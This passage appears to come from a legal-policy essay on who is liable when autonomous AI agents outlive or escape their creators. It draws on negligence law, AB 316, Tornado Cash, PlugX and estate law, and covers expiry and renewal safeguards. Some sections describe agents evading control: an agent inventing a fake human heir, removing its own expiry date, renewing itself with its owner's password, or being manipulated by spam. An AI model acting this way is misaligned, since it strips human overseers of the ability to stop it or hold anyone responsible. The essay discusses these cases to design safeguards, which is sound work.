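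The main motive for releasing agents was to gain trust. People who buy a new coin worry that its creators will sell their own holdings and leave everyone else with worthless tokens. If only the agent holds the key to the wallet, the creators cannot do this. One developer said that people who deposit money with an agent similarly need to know that nobody has built in a back door. Others distrusted concentrated power and did not want any single party to be able to edit an agent.

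Giving up control is therefore partly a way to attract money, which makes the motive commercial as well as ideological. A person who does it for that reason looks more like a business that has chosen to operate without an off switch than like an artist.

The sample is small and leans towards enthusiasts. At least five of the 13 worked for companies that provide decentralised computing or cloud services, the infrastructure such agents run on. The study records what builders say about their motives, but it cannot show how common each motive is.

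Even these builders did not agree that release would free them from the law. One developer, who worked on an agent whose coin a stranger had launched, said "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does." The developer also thought it would be hard to argue that agents were neutral technology if they set harmful goals themselves. The creator of a blockchain social app wanted the law to separate agents from their owners, but worried that this would encourage hacking.

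Hu and colleagues themselves are closer to the view in *Sovereign Agents* that accountability disappears, and they add the holders of an agent's coin to the parties who might be responsible. But an agent being hard to stop is no reason to excuse the person who launched it.

### Letting go as the negligent act

Someone who carelessly releases an agent can be liable for the consequences even after losing the power to prevent them. Negligence depends on whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would have at the time. If liability depended only on present control, a developer could escape it by giving up control.

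A well-known test for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of starting to do $100 of damage a day. An owner with an off switch notices and stops it after two days, when the loss is $200. Without the switch, the agent runs for 500 days until its money runs out, and the loss is $50,000. A 1% chance of preventing the additional $49,800 of damage is worth $498 on average, so leaving out the switch would be negligent if it cost less than that, though juries rarely do such calculations. The same reasoning applies to a spending limit or an end date. All these precautions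 are cheap, and they matter most when nobody will be monitoring the agent.

Owners have tried before to escape liability by abandoning dangerous property. In 1961 a barge carrying about 2.2 million pounds of liquid chlorine sank in the Mississippi, and its owner told the government that it was abandoning the vessel. The government feared a release of poison gas and spent about $3 million recovering the cargo. In *Wyandotte Transportation Co. v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the government could seek to recover such costs from a party whose negligence had sunk a vessel. The decision interpreted a statute about navigable waters and does not bind courts in software cases. But the Court saw no reason for the public to pay for work that was the owner's duty, and that reasoning would weigh against someone who abandons an agent.

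Negligence claims have limits too, because American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss when the defendant has injured nobody and damaged no property. Much of the harm an agent can do online is financial, so a victim might have to prove fraud instead, which usually requires showing that the defendant knowingly made a false statement. Defamation is a more promising claim for someone in Shambaugh's position. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, and an instruction telling the agent to respond without asking would help to show it.

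The releaser can also blame whoever manipulated the agent. At Spore.fun, strangers spammed an agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it treated the token as its own, according to a developer Hu and colleagues interviewed. A stranger who manipulates an agent into harming somebody may share the liability, but a defendant generally remains liable for interference they should have expected. A releaser would struggle to argue that such manipulation was unexpected, because several cases are already public.

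### California's ban on blaming the AI

In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist at Johns Hopkins, uses the Matplotlib case to warn against "responsibility laundering", in which people avoid blame by saying the bot did it. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a version of this excuse in court. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

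The law does not mention release, but anyone who builds or configures an agent and then releases it has at least used it, while someone who only buys an agent's coin probably has not.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it does not create a new kind of liability. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were partly to blame. Someone who released an agent might therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. That argument is close to the banned defence, so courts will have to decide how much of it to allow.

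### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

Morris had tried to limit the worm's spread. It checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally didn't install another if the computer reported that it did. But administrators could have protected their computers by making them report a copy falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check. Computers around the country slowed down or crashed, and dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

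When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

A jury convicted Morris under the federal hacking statute, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that he had never intended to cause damage, but the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that the prosecution had to prove only that he intended to access computers without authorisation. Congress has since rewritten the statute, but someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and causes damage and loss still commits a crime, even if they did not intend the damage or loss.

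Morris's inability to stop his program did not excuse him, so the case is a strong precedent against someone who releases an agent to break into computers and then loses control of it. It is weaker against someone who releases an agent to write code or sell T-shirts and later finds that it has hacked a competitor, because that person never intended unauthorised access. The victim might still win a civil claim for negligence.

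### Tornado Cash

The best-known attempt to build software beyond its makers' control is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Transfers on Ethereum are public, so people have honest reasons to want this privacy, but it is also useful to thieves.

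Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched the service in 2019. The following year, they gave up the ability to change its main pools, in a process that involved more than a thousand volunteers. After that, nobody could alter the pools, shut them down or block anyone from using them.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash. It said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. The sanctions prohibited Americans from using Tornado Cash. Six users sued, and in November 2024 they won in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

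The 1977 sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that ownership includes the right to exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the unchangeable pools, so they were not property and the Treasury could not sanction them. The court recognised that this left a gap and said Congress would have to fill it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

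The same reasoning did not protect the creators. Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the Treasury announced the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges found that he and his partners were responsible for what Tornado Cash did because it worked the way they had designed it.

American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in 2023. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Later that month a senior Justice Department official said the department would not approve new licensing charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralised software who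 had no control over users' money.

At the start of 2026 the pools were still running and free of sanctions, while their creators were still in legal trouble. Pertsev was appealing, Storm had asked the trial judge to overturn his conviction, and Semenov remained at large.

These cases are an imperfect test of whether giving up control ends criminal liability. The founders gave up control of the pools, but they kept running a website that made the pools easier to use, and they profited from a related token. Prosecutors relied heavily on such continuing activities. A developer who released an agent and had no further involvement with it would present a harder case, especially if they had not known that criminals would use it.

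The Fifth Circuit's ruling is also narrow. At most, it protects the small, unchangeable programs that an AI agent might use to handle payments. The language model behind the agent still runs on an ordinary computer whose owner can exclude others, and a person can own the money in the agent's wallet.

### Where a claim against the releaser breaks down

A court that finds the releaser can order them to pay, but it may have no way to make them stop the agent. American courts generally accept that a person should not be jailed for failing to do the impossible, but they are more suspicious when the person arranged the impossibility. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple put the proceeds of a telemarketing scheme into a trust in the Cook Islands and told the court they could no longer get the money back. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against them. A developer who sealed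 an agent in an enclave might face similar scepticism, although jailing the developer would not stop an agent they truly could not reach.

The larger gaps in liability arise when the victim cannot find the releaser or the releaser cannot pay. These gaps also weaken the incentive to be careful. In a 1986 paper on what he called the judgment-proof problem, the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they may cause have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose the owner in the earlier example has only $5,000. Without an off switch, the owner faces a 1% chance of losing it all, an expected cost of $50. With the switch, the expected cost is $2. The owner saves only $48 by installing a switch worth $498 to everyone combined.

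Anonymity makes this worse. If victims identify only one careless releaser in ten, the switch is worth less than $5 to the owner. Even when the releaser is known, bankruptcy can limit what a victim recovers, because in the United States it usually wipes out debts for negligence, though not for wilful and malicious injury.

A ten-year delay between release and injury does not necessarily defeat an ordinary negligence claim, because the clock usually starts when the harm happens or when the victim discovers it. Some states, however, bar product claims a fixed number of years after the sale, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Proof is a harder problem than these deadlines, since the logs may have disappeared and the agent may have rewritten its instructions. The releaser can also argue that nobody could have predicted how an agent would behave after the world around it had changed. That argument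 is weaker if the releaser deliberately paid for ten years of computing, because they chose to leave the agent running for that long.

### Is publishing a model a kind of release?

Companies and researchers often publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Like releasing an agent, this is hard to reverse because the publisher cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights also weakens safeguards. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that a few hours of further training can remove an open model's safety guardrails entirely. Shambaugh notes that self-regulation by the major laboratories does not restrain open models running on people's own computers.

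Publishing a model's weights makes untethered agents easier to create but does not itself create one. Someone has to run the model, and whoever turns it into an agent is that agent's developer or operator in the ordinary sense.

The publisher could nevertheless be liable for harm caused by an agent built on its model. Because the publisher developed the model, AB 316 would stop it from blaming the model's autonomy in a California court. The publisher could still argue that the real cause was the person who turned the model into a harmful agent. The outcome would probably depend on how foreseeable the misuse was and what the publisher had done to prevent it.

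The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model for free would normally be exempt, while a company that gives a model away to support its business might not be.

A developer could publish something between a bare model and a running agent, such as a model packaged with tools, instructions to earn money and copy itself, and a script that starts everything. Whoever ran the script would share responsibility for any harm, but the developer would find it much harder to argue that this person was the real cause, because starting the agent was the only step left.

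## What happens to an agent when its creator dies, vanishes or is dissolved?

An agent can also lose its owner without anybody intending it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) groups together owners who die, owners who lose their keys, and DAOs whose members stop taking part. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs shared software and funds through members' votes on a blockchain.) The grouping makes sense to an engineer because the software may carry on in the same way after each of these events, but they are very different for a victim looking for someone to sue.

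| What happened | Who is left to sue | What happens to the agent's money |
|---|---|---|
| The owner died | The estate for a limited time, and sometimes the heirs | It passes to the estate, though the executor may not have the key |
| The owner lost the keys | The owner | The owner still owns it but cannot spend it |
| The owner's company dissolved | Often nobody, unless a court revives the company | In England, it passes to the Crown |
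| A DAO's members stopped voting | The DAO if it is registered, and possibly its members if it is not | It stays put until somebody winds up the DAO |
| The owner abandoned the agent | The owner, for carelessness in letting it go | Somebody else may be able to claim it |

If the owner has gone missing, a court may let the victim send the legal papers by email or publish a notice, then give judgment in the owner's absence. The victim can collect only if the owner left property that officials can seize. If the owner stays missing long enough, often seven years, a court can declare them dead.

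### What the estate inherits

When a person dies, their debts and most legal claims against them pass to their estate. An executor named in the will or an administrator appointed by a court manages the estate. In England, the *Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934* preserves nearly all claims against a dead person, except those for defamation. If English law had applied to the blog post about Scott Shambaugh and the agent's operator had died, Shambaugh could not have sued the estate for defamation.

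Under the English court rules on *Parties and Group Litigation* (2016), a victim can sue "the estate of" the deceased without waiting for the family to organise itself, and can ask the court to appoint someone to represent the estate. Mills (2021), in *Death and litigation*, lists other options, including applying to administer the estate as one of its creditors. Mills also notes that someone who meddles with a dead person's property can become personally liable for the debts. A relative who quietly took over an agent's wallet might be liable in this way.

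The agent is part of the estate too, along with its accounts and money, but the executor may struggle to get into them. Most American states have laws that let executors ask online companies for a dead customer's digital assets, although a company can usually withhold the contents of private messages unless the customer had agreed to their release. With a crypto wallet, there may be no company to ask. In that case, the estate owns money that only the agent can spend. The executor may not know that the agent exists, because no paper statements about it arrive in the mail.

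Most agents would stop even if the executor did nothing. The bank freezes the dead owner's card, the monthly payment to the host fails, and the host shuts down the server. The difficult cases are agents with their own money and agents whose owners paid years in advance.

Under agency law, a human agent's authority ends when the person they work for dies. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, makes this take effect once the agent has notice of the death. The rule applies to software only by analogy, since a program cannot legally be an agent, and a program may have no way to detect that its owner has died. Applying the rule might release the estate from contracts the program made after the death, but it would not switch the program off or compensate anyone.

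### A death in 2027 and an accident in 2030

Suppose a woman in Minnesota owns an agent that pays for its own server. She dies on 1 March 2027. Her executor pays the debts he knows about, gives the rest to her son, and closes the estate on 1 March 2028. On 1 June 2030, the agent interferes with the refrigeration in a warehouse and ruins $50,000 worth of food.

If the harm had happened while she was alive, the warehouse could have sued her, and after her death it could have claimed against the estate. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Limitations on Presentation of Claims*, it would have had to present that claim by 1 March 2028 at the latest, one year after her death. The Maine Legislature's *Limitations on presentation of claims* allows only nine months.

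The food was still fine in 2028, however, and Minnesota has a separate deadline for claims that arise after a death, which is four months after the claim arises. Suppose the woman had been careless in giving the agent broad powers and no off switch. The warehouse would then have until 1 October 2030 to bring a claim. Her family could reply that the one-year deadline also covers "contingent" claims, which depend on a future event. On that view, her carelessness created a contingent claim before she died, and it expired more than two years before the accident. The warehouse's reading is more natural, because nobody had anything to sue over until the food was ruined.

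Winning that argument would not get the warehouse any money, because the estate has already given everything to the son. The warehouse could try to recover from him instead, but the Minnesota Legislature's *Limitations on Actions and Proceedings Against Distributees* sets another deadline for suing people who have inherited. That deadline is three years after the death or one year after the distribution, whichever is later. Here it passed on 1 March 2030, three months before the accident. The Utah Code's *Limitations on actions and proceedings against distributees* would give the warehouse no more time.

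The warehouse might still recover money from two other sources. Minnesota's deadlines do not stop a claim from reaching the dead person's liability insurance, but many policies cover only accidents that happen while they are in force, and hers probably lapsed in 2027. The agent's wallet is more promising. If the executor never found it, it still belongs to the estate, and a Minnesota court can reopen an estate when more property turns up. The warehouse could then claim the money that keeps the agent running, if somebody could get the key.

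The warehouse would be better off under English law. If a person's act or omission causes damage after their death, the 1934 Act treats the claim as having existed before the death. England has no one-year cut-off, and the ordinary six-year limit for property damage would not run out before 2033. Under the *Trustee Act 1925*, an executor can advertise for claims, wait at least two months and then safely distribute the estate, but a victim can still follow the property into the son's hands. That right does not extend to anyone who bought the property from him, and it may be worthless if he has spent the money.

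Now suppose that the woman had taken every reasonable precaution, and that the agent became dangerous only in 2029, after a new model replaced its old one. She did nothing wrong before she died, so her estate would owe nothing in either country, whatever the deadlines for suing it. The warehouse would need a claim against someone else. An executor who knew about the agent and left it running might have been negligent himself. If the son had been collecting the agent's earnings, he would be its operator, and the estate deadlines would not protect him from a claim about his own conduct. The host might be liable if it had ignored complaints. If the woman had bought the agent from a developer, the warehouse might have a product claim against the developer.

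If none of these people did anything wrong, the warehouse bears the loss unless some form of strict liability applies. Leibo and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they write that a search for a responsible person would fail. In their example, nobody is responsible for the agent once its owner dies, which leaves out the estate, the executor and the heirs. The victim may have several people to pursue for a few years after a death.

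A person who builds an agent to run indefinitely should expect it to outlive them. Failing to arrange for someone to take over, or for the agent to stop, could therefore be negligence committed before death, which would make cases without fault rarer. This argument is untested, but it fits the English statute well because the statute covers omissions as well as acts.

### When a company closes or a DAO goes quiet

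A dissolved company leaves even less behind than a dead person. In England and Wales, everything the company still owned passes automatically to the Crown as bona vacantia, or ownerless goods, according to the Government Legal Department's *Bona vacantia dissolved companies (BVC1)*. The company's liabilities do not pass to the Crown and normally disappear. The estate of someone who dies without a will or close relatives also goes to the Crown, and American states have similar rules.

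On paper, then, an English start-up's forgotten agent would belong to the Crown, which has ample funds but is unlikely to act like an owner. The department does not manage or insure the property it receives, and it can disclaim anything it does not want, in which case the law treats the property as never having passed to the Crown. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the Crown generally has three years to disclaim property after learning of it. It usually disclaims property that is disputed or carries potential liabilities. It might therefore sell a profitable agent that had caused no trouble, but would probably disclaim one that had just ruined a warehouse full of food.

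The victim's better option is to ask a court to restore the dissolved company to the register under the *Companies Act 2006*, and then sue it. There is no fixed deadline for applying if the claim is for personal injury, but otherwise the victim must apply within six years of the dissolution. The law then treats the company as if it had existed all along. Since a dead person cannot be careless after death, a restored company is easier to blame for a lack of supervision.

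If the owner in the example had been an English company that dissolved on 1 March 2027, the warehouse would have until 1 March 2033 to have it restored. The restored company would have whatever assets remained, which might be only the agent's wallet or an old insurance policy. In Delaware, where many American start-ups are registered, a dissolved corporation can generally be sued for three years. That period would have ended on 1 March 2030, again three months too early. However, a Delaware court can appoint a receiver later if the corporation still has undistributed property.

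DAOs rarely end so neatly, because members can stop voting without anyone declaring the DAO closed. If it never registered as a company, a court might treat it as an ordinary partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. In November 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against Lido DAO and some of its large investors to proceed on this theory. A member who has merely stopped voting may not have left the partnership, and so may still be liable.

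Wyoming lets DAOs register as limited liability companies. A form from the Wyoming Secretary of State lists events that require a DAO to dissolve, including when it has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year, and when it is no longer under the control of at least one natural person. Algorithms may still manage a DAO, according to the office's *DAOs FAQs*.

The rule is a sensible attempt to keep a person attached to the organisation, but it has two weaknesses. If a DAO's agent is still trading, that may count as action by the DAO, so the year of inactivity might never begin. And dissolving the DAO doesn't automatically stop the agent. Unless whoever winds up the DAO also shuts the agent down, it will keep running after the victim has lost a defendant.

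### The PlugX worm

There is good evidence that harmful code can keep spreading after its makers lose interest. PlugX is a program that gives hackers control of other people's computers. In 2020 the Chinese group Mustang Panda released a version that copied itself onto USB drives and infected the next computer each drive was plugged into. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that the worm spread so widely that its operators could probably no longer manage all the infected machines. They seem to have abandoned the server they used to control the worm.

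Every copy contacted the same internet address for instructions. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took control of that address, paying $7 according to The Record. Over the next six months, about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contacted Sekoia's server, and the worm was still spreading at around 20,000 infections a day. These figures count internet addresses, so the number of infected machines could be higher or lower, since computers in an office may share one address and a single laptop may use many.

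After buying the address, Sekoia could have sent commands to all these computers, and so could anyone who had bought it first. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), written by the two Sekoia researchers who took over the address, warns that criminals can still find new uses for a botnet everyone considers dead.

The worm had a built-in self-delete command. Sending it would change other people's computers without their permission, which could be illegal, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks and 22 were interested in cleaning them. Ten went ahead, supervised by the Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, about 11 per address.

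The American part of the operation needed nine court warrants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says the FBI first tested the command to make sure it didn't damage anything else, and had removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks by 3 January 2025. Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) says at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023.

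The French and American counts total fewer than 10,000, while about 100,000 addresses a day had been contacting the server in April 2024. The units differ, so this isn't a success rate, but many infections probably survived. The command also couldn't reach offline computers or infected USB drives that weren't plugged in.

PlugX was abandoned, but its makers were not anonymous. The Justice Department says that the Chinese government paid Mustang Panda to develop it. The authorities removed the program from thousands of machines without catching its makers or getting any help from them. The clean-up did not compensate the victims, who would have needed a defendant to get compensation.

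### Why an adapting agent would be harder to clean up

The clean-up relied on PlugX staying the same. Researchers could study one copy and know how the others would respond. All the copies contacted one address and obeyed the same command.

An AI agent might not stay the same for long, because it collects memories, may rewrite its own instructions, and may have its underlying model replaced. Hu and Fangting argue that an owner normally notices when an agent's behaviour starts to drift and corrects it. After the owner dies, nobody does this, and small changes accumulate. An agent that stumbles on a way of making money can afford to keep running, so changes that bring in money are more likely to last, whether or not the owner would have approved of them. Two copies of the same agent might behave quite differently after a few years, and a fix that worked on one could fail on the other.

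There is little evidence of long-term drift. Hu and Fangting point to Spore.fun, whose agents developed different opinions after exposure to social media, but that experiment was short and its developers were around throughout. Drift also doesn't necessarily make an agent more durable. Companies regularly retire old models, and an agent that had no way of choosing a new one would stop working.

A worm has a large advantage over a law-abiding agent because it doesn't pay for anything. PlugX ran on its victims' computers and used their electricity, so it needed no income, and no hosting company could cut it off for failing to pay. An agent that broke into other people's machines would combine the worst features of both, because it could adapt and would not need money.

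### A fictional law of inheritance for agents

Hu, who also co-wrote the study of Spore.fun, created this proposal with Fangting as speculative design, a method that uses invented objects to think through possible futures. It is a fake technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035, on a website that copies the look of the official registry. To write it, the two played a game against themselves with the help of language models. One side designed rules to keep a person responsible for every agent, and the other looked for ways around them.

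The main rule requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, witnesses report the death to a registry, and the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, people who have proved they are human vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a shared commons, much as ownerless property passes to the Crown. The same procedure applies when an owner loses the keys or a DAO can no longer gather enough votes to act.

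Some attacks target the proof of death. Someone could bribe witnesses to report that a living owner had died, then take the agent as the supposed heir. Someone with a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep collecting the agent's earnings. The paper treats murder as the gravest risk, because if a valuable agent changes hands automatically when a particular person dies, somebody has a reason to kill that person.

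The same problems arise without AI. In 1975 relatives of an Indian farmer, Lal Bihari, had him registered as dead to get his land, and it took him 19 years to be declared alive again. Life insurance and ordinary wills also give people a motive for murder, so courts refuse to let killers inherit. A court can undo an ordinary inheritance, but an automatic transfer on a blockchain may be impossible to reverse.

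The designers respond by requiring more witnesses, delaying each transfer, and giving the supposedly dead owner time to object. These fixes work within the story, but they also bring back the registrars, notaries and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

In the last attack, the agent arranges to be inherited by a person who doesn't exist. It sets up an empty DAO and creates a false human identity, using black-market identity documents and hired people who pass the biometric checks. It then names this invented person as its heir. After the real owner dies, the registry lists the invented person as a verified human owner.

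Hu and Fangting conclude that the game never reaches a stable outcome, because the only answer to a fake person is a stricter identity check, which an agent may eventually learn to pass. That conclusion deserves little weight, because they chose the moves for both sides and decided when to stop, and such a game can't show how often an attack would work or what it would cost. No agent is known to have done anything like the final move. A more immediate worry is that a human criminal would use the same trick. People already hide behind nominee directors and false identities, and they could name a fictitious heir without AI.

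The game is more useful for showing where a mandatory heir would fail even if nobody cheated. Hu and Fangting ask what happens when an heir refuses. Ordinary heirs can turn down an inheritance, and a sensible person would turn down an agent that was attracting lawsuits. Profitable, harmless agents would then easily find heirs, while the dangerous ones, which most need someone in charge, would end up in the commons. The Crown's practice of disclaiming troublesome property has the same effect.

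The rule also binds only people who choose to follow it, as the paper acknowledges. Anyone can put an agent that ignores the standard on a public blockchain. A small part of the scheme does exist. ERC-7878, a draft Ethereum standard from 2025, lets people leave digital tokens to an heir after a published obituary and a waiting period. But an agent, unlike a token, may keep trading while the family settles the estate.

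### Expiry dates and regular renewal

Most agents can be turned off, because they need a rented computer and a model to run on. It may be easier to arrange for such an agent to stop than to find it a new owner. Hu and Fangting choose inheritance instead, partly because they make the more pessimistic assumption that nobody can turn the agent off.

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. Internet data packets already have something similar. Each packet carries a number that every router along the way reduces by one, and the router that reduces it to zero discards the packet, so lost packets don't circulate forever. Jonathan Zittrain has suggested similar limits for agents, based on time or number of actions. A fixed date suits an agent with a limited job, such as selling tickets for a festival, but works less well for a long-running service, because the owner will be tempted to set the date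 decades ahead.

The alternative is to have a person periodically renew the agent's permission to run. If the person dies or forgets about the agent, it stops. Nobody has to prove a death, so there is no registry to bribe. Nobody has to find an heir either, although an heir who wants to keep the agent can start renewing its permission and would then be its operator.

A shorter renewal interval stops an agent sooner after its owner dies, but makes it more likely that a living owner will forget a renewal and stop the agent by accident. With renewal every 90 days, an agent whose owner dies at a random moment runs for another 45 days on average and never for more than 90. The agent in the earlier negligence example, which did $100 of damage a day for 500 days, would do at most $9,000 of damage after its owner's death instead of $50,000. Weekly renewal would reduce the maximum to $700. But if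 there is a 1% chance of missing each renewal, an agent on a weekly cycle has a 41% chance of stopping by accident in a given year, compared with about 4% on a 90-day cycle. A few reminders would help, and so would pausing the agent instead of deleting it.

Who enforces the deadline matters more than its length. An agent that can rewrite its own code might remove an expiry date stored there, on purpose or through a bad edit. A host could enforce the date from outside by shutting down the server. A smart contract that holds the agent's money could also enforce it, by paying out only if the owner has signed recently. Persuasion would not work on such a contract, but the contract would control only the money that the agent had not already moved elsewhere.

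An expiry date shows that someone is still looking after a system only if a human has to do the renewing. Website security certificates expire, and since March 2026 new ones have lasted no more than 200 days. Most sites now have software that renews them automatically, so a valid certificate is no evidence that anyone is still looking after the site. An agent that held its owner's password could renew itself in the same way. Google lets people choose what happens to their accounts after a period of inactivity, but an agent that kept sending email from the account would presumably look like an active user.

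An impostor could therefore defeat renewal as well as the mandatory heir. But renewal gives investigators more chances to notice, because a false owner would have to fool the system every 90 days for as long as the agent ran, while a false heir has to fool it only once.

Someone who releases an agent on purpose can leave out all of these devices. But most people who die unexpectedly never meant to leave an agent running, and many would accept a default that stopped their agents. Hosts are well placed to set one. A host could sell computing one year at a time and require a person to confirm each renewal, so that no customer could pay for ten years in advance and forget about it.

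## What if the creator is known but beyond the court's reach?

A developer can be alive, solvent and easy to find and still escape responsibility, because courts have little power to compel people in other countries. Even after tracing the agent to its creator, the victim needs help from another country's authorities, or needs the creator to have assets, such as a bank account, that the victim's own courts can seize.

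### Rules, hearings and enforcement

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for people's conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to make someone comply, for example by seizing property, shutting down a server or making an arrest.

States claim broad power to make rules, both for their own citizens anywhere in the world and for foreigners whose acts have effects at home. Australia's hacking offences, for example, can apply to someone who has never been to the country if the results of their conduct occur there.

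The third power is much narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The judgment left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. Britain can therefore make it a crime for a Texan to run a certain kind of agent, but British police cannot enter a data centre in Texas to shut the agent down.

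Countries disagree most about the second power. Suppose a man in Warsaw tells an agent to find customers anywhere it can, and it defrauds a retired teacher in Leeds and another in Ohio. An English court can let the Leeds teacher sue him in England because she suffered her loss there. American courts require more. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the defendant's own conduct must connect him with the state, and that injuring someone who lives there is not enough. The Ohio teacher would have to argue that the agent's choice of Ohio counts as the man's choice, and there is little precedent either way.

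The English approach is better for victims, but other countries may not enforce the resulting judgments. Before enforcing a foreign judgment, a court normally checks, by its own country's standards, whether the foreign court had a good enough reason to hear the case. A case with only a weak connection to the country where it was heard may fail that check.

The man in Warsaw is still within reach, because either teacher could sue him in Poland, where a court has all three powers over him. She would need a Polish lawyer, and the case might cost more than she lost. An agent is untethered only if its creator's home courts can't help either.

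### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces the ability to search them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and several European regulators decided that Clearview had broken the regulation.

Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists fines of €20 million each from Italy, Greece and France in 2022, and another €5.2 million from France in 2023 for not complying with an earlier order. The Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in September 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom and its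 Italian partner.

Greece could not deliver its decision to Clearview. Its foreign ministry sent the decision to the Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address, but nobody from the company collected it, according to a consular document from September 2024. A Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment." Italy also tried to notify Clearview through its consulate. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reports that an Italian commissioner then asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help notifying the company.

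Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU for officials to seize, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect the fines. American courts have refused to collect foreign fines for two centuries. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and the model statute that many American states use for foreign judgments still does not cover fines or taxes.

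This limits regulators more than victims, because the same statute generally lets American courts enforce a foreign award of damages if the trial was fair and the foreign court had a proper connection with the defendant. Someone in Athens who won damages from Clearview would have a better chance of collecting in New York than the Greek regulator has.

The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and it began investigating whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and the warnings may have helped keep it that way, but they did not remove Europeans from the database. Its former chief executive said the company could not remove French residents because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is French.

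In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A conviction could expose the managers to prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe, which is harder for executives to avoid than for a company.

Britain is the one place in Europe where Clearview appealed. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and a tribunal ruled the following year that he had no power to do so. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that software that collects and sorts people's data so that someone can profile them later is monitoring them, even if no human watches them. It also held that the law covers processing that relates to monitoring by somebody else. A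 foreign developer whose agent compiled files on people in Britain could therefore fall under British law even if no person ever read the files.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days in October 2026. The case is about whether Britain can make and apply the rule. Even if the regulator won outright, it would still have to collect £7.5 million from a company in New York.

### Finding somebody inside the EU to answer

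One way around this problem is to require foreign companies to keep a local representative, as the GDPR already does. Clearview AI never appointed one, and in May 2023 Austria's regulator ordered it to do so, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023).

The EU's AI Act uses the same device. It covers companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. It also covers foreign providers and users of an AI system if the system's output is used in the EU. The Act's preamble refers to output intended for use there, so a Brazilian counterpart of the man in Warsaw might argue that he never intended his agent to operate in Europe.

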